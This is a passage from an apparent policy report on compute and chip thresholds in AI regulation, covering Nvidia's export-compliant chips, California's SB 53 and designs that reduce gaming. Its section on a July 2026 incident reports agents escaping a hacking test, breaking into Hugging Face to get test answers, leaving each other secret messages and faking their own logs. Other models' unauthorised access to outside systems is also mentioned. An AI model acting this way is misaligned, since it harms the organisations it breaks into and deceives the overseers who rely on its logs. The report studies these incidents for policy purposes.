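Amodei has since put more weight on capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. He wants the law to apply only to the leading companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He would have regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute. A qualified government agency would set the threshold values. The agency would still have to decide which companies to test before their models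 were finished, which it couldn't do with a capability test.

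## AI chips designed to fit export limits

The United States also sets thresholds on the chips used to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell chips above certain speeds to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has designed at least three products to stay below the limits. These are too few for a statistical test of bunching, but Nvidia published their specifications and said publicly that it had designed them to comply.

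### What the limits are meant to achieve

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to plan military operations, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. In its second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau added a concern that frontier AI models could help with cyberattacks and missile guidance.

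The underlying quantity is therefore the computing power available in China for these purposes. US officials can't observe it, because a company can use the same chip to recommend videos or simulate a missile. But they can read a chip's speed in its manual or brochure, and the rules require them to use the highest figure the manufacturer claims. The agency also said it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so it needed a threshold to separate the chips that worried it from the rest.

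### The 2022 test, the A800 and the H800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it both scored at least 4,800 for calculation and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The calculation score was trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip worked on. The connection threshold did not count a chip's connections to its own memory. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave chips idle.

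The limits almost exactly matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and it exchanges 600 gigabytes of data per second. Its successor, the H100, was well above both limits. Officials began with a presumption of refusing most licences for such chips.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could escape it by lowering either number. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was selling China the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The company had known roughly what the limits would be since August, when the government wrote to it about the A100 and H100.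 In March 2023 it confirmed that it had also made a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, which exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the original.

The slower connections were those between chips in the same server. Servers exchange data over a separate network, which the change did not affect.

### Total processing performance

The agency revised the test in October 2023, after learning that chips outside the first rule could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. According to the National Law Review, the agency dropped connection speed from the test. A chip now needs a licence if its calculation speed is high enough, or if its speed is lower but high relative to the chip's area.

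*Total processing performance*, or TPP, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets conventionally count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the advertised speed. For Nvidia's H200, Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore

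989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

If a chip's score varies with the length of the numbers it processes, the rule uses the highest score. It ignores the doubled speeds that manufacturers often advertise, which a chip reaches only when it can skip calculations involving zeros.

*Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. The agency added it because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match a restricted one. Two chips with a TPP of 2,500 each, for example, would equal an A100. The rule has two tiers for data-centre chips:

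| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Exporter must notify the agency, which can object | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Exporter must notify the agency, which can object | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The A800 and H800 calculate as fast as the originals, so both now needed a licence. But the density test doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, so a buyer could still combine four chips rated at 1,500 to exceed an A100's TPP. Each extra chip needs its own memory and connections, which makes this workaround expensive.

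The second tier also means that a manufacturer has to keep a single-piece processor's TPP below 2,400 to sell it freely. A chip at or above that level avoids both tiers only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of processor. Chipmakers' machines can print only about 860 square millimetres in one piece.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below that ceiling. Nvidia used the large H100 processor with many of its calculating units switched off. These units still count towards the area, so the density was only about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

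Since the new rule no longer counted connection speed, Nvidia restored it to the full 900 gigabytes per second. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100:

| Chip | TPP | Connection to other chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
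| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

*Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which a processor can read data from its memory. It matters most when a model is writing an answer, because a language model writes one token at a time and the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses for each one. A dense model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that much about 57 times a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second for one user, compared with 48 for an H100. The H20 needs less than half a millisecond to do the calculations for each token, so its processor is idle for most of the time it takes to read the parameters.

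The comparison changes when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them for every user's next token. In this example, the H20 reaches its limit of about 2,100 tokens a second at roughly 37 users, and the H100 is faster with more than about 44. With 300 users, the H100 is almost seven times as fast. Real services fall in between. The chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, which favours the H20 when conversations are long.

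In training, a chip does many calculations for each piece of data it reads, so the H20's low TPP is a handicap. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the calculating speed of one H100. Reinforcement learning is an exception because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, and much of that work depends on memory bandwidth.

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) was 15% of the H100's, but the H20 was better for some work. In early 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were ordering more H20s to run models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

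### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory beside the processor in AI chips, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The control covered only memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory attached.

In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required an export licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July it said officials had promised to grant licences, and in August the government agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. But the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

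On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications for China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

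This time, officials set the limits to fit existing chips. AMD's MI325X, an example named in the rule, has a TPP of 20,800 according to Introl, which is 1% below the limit. The H200 is much further below both limits.

A manufacturer would gain little by designing a new chip to sit just under these limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Exports to China can't exceed half the number that the company has shipped to American customers, so a chip sold only in China could never qualify. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment.

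The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that the US government had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. But a US official told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

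By then, the main obstacle may have been the Chinese government, which has restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval. The low sales are therefore poor evidence of how strict the American limits are.

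The American rules may soon change again. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add to the annual defence bill three bills that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress has yet to pass the defence bill.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this form of substitution. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

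Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new threshold. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to a combined TPP of more than 12 million. About 758 H200s would reach that total. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for trained models.

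The rule adds up the TPP of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it just by splitting the chips between buildings. But Morrison Foerster, a law firm, advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese companies from what they provide to others. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* notes that the rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts. This exemption depends on what customers do with the chips, which is closer to the underlying concern than a chip's speed but harder to check.

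### What DeepSeek did with its H800s

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, one of the strongest models then available for anyone to download. According to its technical report, the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this cost $5.6 million, not including earlier research and experiments. American companies could sell H800s to China without a licence for most of 2023, so DeepSeek could have obtained the chips lawfully.

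DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slower connections. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to travel between chips. The engineers let each token use experts on at most four servers, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. In a later paper, they explained that they had also avoided splitting layers across several chips during training, a common technique that needs fast connections.

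V3 is strong evidence that the 2022 limit did not stop a skilled Chinese company from training a leading model. The limit may still have hindered DeepSeek, but nobody knows how much better the model would have been with H100s, or with many more chips. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

V3 also does not show that the 2023 limit failed, because that limit covers the H800. But the limit restricted only new sales, so DeepSeek could keep using the H800s it had already bought long after Nvidia had to stop selling them.

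### Defeat or compliance?

In early December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But about a week later she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except for the most powerful ones, which Chinese companies could use to train frontier models.

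The A800 and H800 fit the first view better. They kept all of the original chips' calculating speed, and the agency concluded that chips outside its rule could be nearly as good for training. Nvidia complied fully with the rule, but it could do so by giving up the feature its customers would miss least.

The H20 is a harder case. It was much weaker for training than the chips it replaced, so selling it was close to what Raimondo said she wanted. But it was not much weaker for running models, and was sometimes better. A million H20s have the combined calculating speed of about 150,000 H100s, but the combined memory bandwidth of about 1.2 million H100s. The 2023 rule limited the performance of each chip but not the number sold, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025.

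Some of the H20's value came from changes in AI models after Nvidia designed the chip. Developers began releasing models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which made memory bandwidth more important. A rule written mainly to limit training would have become a weaker limit on Chinese AI even if Nvidia had chosen slower memory.

The case for treating these sales as compliance also depends on what Chinese companies would have used instead. If they would have bought equally good Chinese chips, refusing to sell them the H20 would have cost Nvidia money and achieved little. But if they would have had less computing power, the sales helped them do what the United States wanted to prevent. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that it expects Chinese chipmakers to benefit when American chips are scarce, but Chinese companies were still willing to buy the H200 when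 they could.

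## Capable AI models below the compute threshold: efficiency or avoidance?

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. He said these included models that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", and credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, says that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure on 4 December and added that many of the models had used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 53 also counts.

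Neither man gave a total for any individual model, so outsiders have to guess. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from evidence such as prices and chip speeds, had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but in a reply to backslashN he cut that estimate by roughly three quarters. He now thinks that the later Opus 4 models and possibly Opus 5 used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models used more.

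SB 53's threshold misses the smaller models whatever the reason for their low compute totals, but the reason affects what happens next. If developers are limiting compute to avoid the law, they should stop just below the threshold and adjust if legislators move it. If training simply needs less compute than before, capable models will keep falling below any fixed threshold without anyone gaming the rule or otherwise reacting to it.

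### Getting more out of the same compute

Developers pay for compute, so they try to use less of it. If a third of the text in a training set is duplicates or junk that the model learns nothing from, removing it cuts the computation by a third without making the model worse. Such savings multiply, so a developer that also finds a design needing a third fewer operations per token cuts the total by more than half.

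Many of the largest recent gains came after pre-training. A 2025 essay by the research group Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Some of the gain came from o1's longer answers rather than its training, but a threshold on training compute doesn't count the compute used to answer either.

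DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a similar case. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, but a regulator adding up training operations would have recorded an increase of about 20% over the pre-training of the model it started from.

Kaplan published figures that separate the two stages more cleanly. He compared models' pre-training loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed to measure general capability:

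| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four and came third. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses are nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

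These gains took unusually little compute because reinforcement learning started from a small base. Epoch AI reported that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training uses a tenth as much compute as pre-training, one tenfold increase makes the two equal. A second would multiply total training compute by more than five, so either the growth must slow or the total must rise with it.

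OpenAI's record of its pre-training loss, published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that the source of progress has since changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. The loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

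His conclusion may understate the contribution of pre-training. A developer can use a better method to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. That improvement would show in the training compute, which OpenAI's chart leaves out, but not in the loss.

### Small models taught by large ones

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that came next. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

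The commercial reason for this is unrelated to regulation. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted in December 2024 that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. A company that can move most of a large model's ability into a mid-sized one has little reason to sell the large one. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had finished a Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it private, and used it to produce training data and judge answers for Sonnet.

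Developers now routinely train models on the outputs of other models. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 partly on data that other models had generated.

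It isn't obvious how a regulator should count the compute used to train a teacher model. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then five students with 3 × 10²⁵ each. If each student's total includes all of the teacher's compute, it comes to 2.3 × 10²⁶, which exceeds California's threshold. If the company divides the teacher's compute equally among the students, each total is 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. If it counts only the student's own training, as Epoch AI says current policies typically do, each total is 3 × 10²⁵, also below the threshold. The choice of method doesn't change the students' capabilities.

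The students' low totals can also understate the compute needed to make such models, because someone without access to a strong teacher couldn't train the same student with 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Working harder on the answer

A user can often get a better result from the same model by using more inference compute. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in one attempt out of five. If it makes ten independent attempts and a program tests each answer, at least one will be right 89% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The gain also depends on being able to recognise a right answer, which is easier for code than for legal advice.

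Whether making many attempts with a smaller model takes less total compute than training a better one depends on how often people use it. Suppose ten attempts by a model with 300 billion parameters, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, are as good as one attempt by a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 5 × 10²⁶. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the smaller model needs 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem and the larger one 2 × 10¹⁶. The smaller model took 4.5 × 10²⁶ fewer operations to train but uses 4 × 10¹⁶ more on each problem, so its total compute stays lower for about the first 11 billion problems.

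A company with 100 million customers would reach that total after about 110 problems per customer, so it might do better to train the larger model, but a person who wants help with one attack needs only a few problems solved. Training compute is therefore a particularly poor guide to what a determined user can do on the rare occasions that laws against catastrophic risk are meant to address.

Software around a model can also make it more capable without further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, an Anthropic product that makes a Claude model a much better programmer by letting it run programs and use outside tools.

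### How fast the requirement is falling

Public estimates are rough, and they measure different things. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This estimate covers progress from all causes, including bigger training runs. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought a very large part of the acceleration came from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI attributes its own fast progress in pre-training in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's explanation does not separate the effect of better methods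 from that of more spending.

Nesov guesses that the pre-training methods that became available in 2026 can achieve the same results with about a third of the compute. If Anthropic needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the first version of Fable, as he also guesses, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10²⁶. A second threefold gain would reduce that to about 3.3 × 10²⁵. Both inputs are one person's estimates, but they suggest that a model clearly above California's threshold one year could be matched the next by a model at or below it.

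### What crossing the line costs

Many critics of compute thresholds expect developers to game them. This would happen on a significant scale only if the duties were burdensome enough to be worth avoiding, developers could cut compute without losing much capability, they did so because of the rule, and regulators could not notice or correct it.

SB 53's duties are light. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular safety standards and only requires developers to explain what they do about catastrophic risk. Companies must publish reports, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers, and large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The maximum penalty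 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

A company also can't avoid most of these obligations by keeping only some of its models below the threshold, because it becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training any model above 10²⁶ operations. If Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic already is one, and keeping Opus below the threshold would let it avoid little more than the paperwork for Opus.

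Complying with California's rules could become more costly. After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked the state for stricter rules, including monitoring of models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, a state report recommended compulsory outside testing at every stage of development and powers to order a shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If legislators attached duties like these to the 10²⁶ threshold, developers would have a much stronger reason to stay below it than they do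 now.

### What a developer gives up

Efficiency gains make it easy to cut compute and still match last year's models, but a developer that does so to stay below the threshold gives up the better model it could have built. A developer that gets three times as much from each operation can match an old model with a third of the compute, or build a much better one with the same compute as before.

A company trying to lead the field would give up a lot by staying below the threshold. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. Anthropic has postponed pre-training of a larger model to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, 15 times California's threshold. Companies that want to sell a good, cheap model, or to catch up with last year's leaders, would give up much less.

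Efficiency is a more serious problem for a rule aimed at a fixed level of danger than for one aimed at the leaders, and it can become a problem even if nobody is avoiding the rule. backslashN worries that international agreements to slow AI depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, and that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that whether they are enough depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need.

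### Looking for a motive

There is no known case of a developer choosing its training compute to avoid a legal duty. This is weak evidence that it never happens, since companies rarely publish their compute and would have no reason to disclose such a decision. SB 53 has also been in force only since January 2026, and developers plan large training runs well in advance. There is some indirect evidence, and most of it favours efficiency over avoidance as the explanation.

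How far models fall below the threshold can help show whether developers were avoiding it. Avoidance should leave models bunched just under 10²⁶ operations, because a developer that wanted to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ would lose little by staying below the threshold, while one that wanted 3 × 10²⁶ would have to give up two-thirds of its planned compute. The rule gives developers no reason to stop as low as 3 × 10²⁵. Kaplan's remark that many Claude models used far less than 10²⁶ is therefore evidence against avoidance for those models, but not for any that used just under 10²⁶.

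The timing also points to ordinary commercial reasons, though not conclusively. The shift to smaller models that Understanding AI described was under way in 2024, before SB 53 existed. In early 2025, according to the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. No American rule with a 10²⁶ threshold was in force by then, but President Biden's order, which had the same threshold, lasted until January 2025 and so probably applied during much of the model's training. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if it meant to stay below the threshold.

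DeepSeek is a useful comparison because American export controls, rather than a wish to avoid Californian regulation, limit its compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that DeepSeek's latest models were below SB 53's threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack or trick into misbehaving than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A shortage of chips can therefore keep a developer's compute as low as deliberate avoidance would.

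Anthropic's lobbying doesn't fit the avoidance explanation well either. In June 2026, it proposed a federal threshold of 10²⁵. A company that had designed its models to stay below 10²⁶ would be unlikely to propose a lower threshold, though it might still gain if the rule burdened its competitors more.

AI companies do design products around thresholds when enough is at stake, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. Less is at stake under SB 53, which determines whether a company has to publish a report, than under the export limits, which determined whether Nvidia could sell a chip in one of its largest markets. Kaplan himself expects developers to respond to a tighter rule. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree to limit pre-training loss, a limit GPT-4.5 would reach before the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that such a limit would be easy to game and could push developers towards more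 reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores in harmful ways. SB 53 doesn't create that incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning, because it counts compute from both stages of training.

A developer could also lie about its compute, but that would break the law rather than reveal a weakness in the choice of proxy.

### What regulators can see and change

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a model is above or below the threshold. Nesov's first compute estimate for the Opus 4 models was about four times his current one and wrongly put them above it. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models were above 10²⁶, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected the other major developers to cross the threshold soon, but more than a year later most of Anthropic's new models still had not.

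California's SB 53 relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. Those checks have been slow to start. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local.

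The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether the definitions let developers know before training if the law will cover them, are simple to apply, and allow outsiders to verify who is covered. Compute does well on the first test and less well on the others, as the example of the teacher and its five students shows. But only the legislature can change the definition, so a correction could take another year or more, whereas the European Commission can designate a capable model itself.

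The claim that regulators can't correct the threshold is therefore fairly accurate for California at present, but much less so for the EU. The claim that developers are cutting compute because of the rule has the least support. The evidence shows that developers don't need that motive for capable models to end up below the threshold.

### The Hugging Face break-in and SB 53

SB 53 has other conditions besides its compute threshold, and an incident in July 2026 tested them. Agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI had to report this to the state.

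SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No such harm occurred at Hugging Face.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the break-in met all these conditions. When they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that METR's investigators later found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the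 deception easier to establish. The increase in catastrophic risk is still hard to show from an attack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The duty to report depends on both the harm and whether the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so he could have meant either threshold. His office later said that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which suggests that the office was referring to the type of incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also attributes the gap to the law's high threshold for harm.

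Unless the deception category applied, the harm conditions alone excluded the break-in, and a lower compute threshold would not by itself have made it reportable. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train the two models, so it is unknown whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the incident.

The state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends widening the range of incidents that companies must report. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. If the Claude models involved were among those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, widening the range would not make a similar incident reportable unless legislators also changed the compute threshold.

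## Rule designs that reduce the gain from gaming

Critics of California's SB 53 worry that it creates a "regulatory cliff". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that companies might keep their training compute just below 10²⁶ operations, or arrange their business to stay under the $500 million revenue threshold. Legislators can reduce the incentive to do this in several ways, but all of them have drawbacks, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from outside AI.

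### Measuring closer to the underlying quantity

The closer a measure is to what the regulator cares about, the less room it leaves for substitution and measurement gaming. A fishing crew can't save quota by discarding fish if cameras record everything it catches. The best evidence comes from Chinese cities, where reported pollution jumped as soon as automated monitors replaced local staff's reports.

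Measures closer to the outcome that matters usually cost more and often come later. Fuel meters, for example, show what a car burns only after someone has bought it. A closer measure can also be easier to manipulate. Heim and Koessler thought this was true of capability tests.

### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied how an agency should use a measure that people can inflate. Each person in their model has a natural value *η*, which the agency wants to know, and a gaming ability *γ*. The agency sees only a measure *x* and gives the person a benefit of *βx* plus a constant. People respond by raising the measure to

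*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *m* is how easy the measure is to manipulate. If everyone inflated it equally, the agency could subtract the inflation. But gaming ability varies, so a high *x* may come from a high natural value or from skilful gaming.

Suppose *η* and *γ* are unrelated and equally variable, and *m* is 1. Before anyone games, *x* equals *η*, so a naive agency sets *β* at 1. People then game so much that, even after the agency corrects for the average inflation, its decisions are no more accurate than if it had ignored the data. The agency could repeatedly re-estimate the relationship and adjust the rule until it fits the data that people produce in response, which happens when *β* is about 0.68.

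Frankel and Kartik prove that a weight below this point is better. In this example the best weight is about 0.59, which reduces the average squared error by about 9%. At 0.68 the rule fits the data as well as it can, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens the fit but reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative.

The agency has to commit to the lower weight, because once people game less, the new data seem to justify a weight of about 0.74. If the agency adopts that weight, the gaming returns.

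The result assumes that gaming produces nothing useful and that the agency cares only about accuracy. A carmaker that fits better tyres to reduce its tax also saves fuel, so a regulator might want to keep that incentive strong. Frankel and Kartik studied benefits that rise in proportion to the measure, not thresholds, so for a regulator with a threshold their result is only a general reason to make less depend on a manipulable measure than past data seem to justify.

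### Replacing a step with a gradual schedule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, even though thresholds divide cases sharply. Replacing a threshold with a gradual schedule weakens bunching because a tiny change in the proxy no longer brings a large reward.

Replacing one large step with several small ones can achieve part of this. In the earlier example of a notch, a charge of £100 that began at 1,000 units led about 200 owners to move below the line, at a total cost of about £6,700. Suppose the charge instead rises in four steps of £25, placed 100 units apart, and owners are spread evenly across the range. Only owners within 50 units above a step now move below it. Twice as many owners move in total, but they spend an average of about £8 each instead of £33, so the total cost falls by half.

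Japan's very small cars provide some evidence that makers game a rule less when they gain less from it. Their fuel-economy targets changed little from one weight class to the next, and their makers mostly didn't add weight to reach an easier target. But a smooth schedule can still distort choices, as the American targets based on vehicle footprint do, and the distortion is harder to detect because vehicles don't cluster at thresholds.

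A gradual schedule also needs accurate measurements across the whole range, not just near a single threshold. Some duties can't be divided. A developer can't usefully publish half a safety framework, although a regulator could require more days of outside testing for larger models.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July, uses tiers instead. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents. "Large" developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly outside audit. "Very large" developers would need ongoing review by a government-licensed organisation of whether their precautions are adequate. Each tier still begins at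 a notch, but each notch is smaller than if all the duties began together.

### Joining criteria with "and" or "or"

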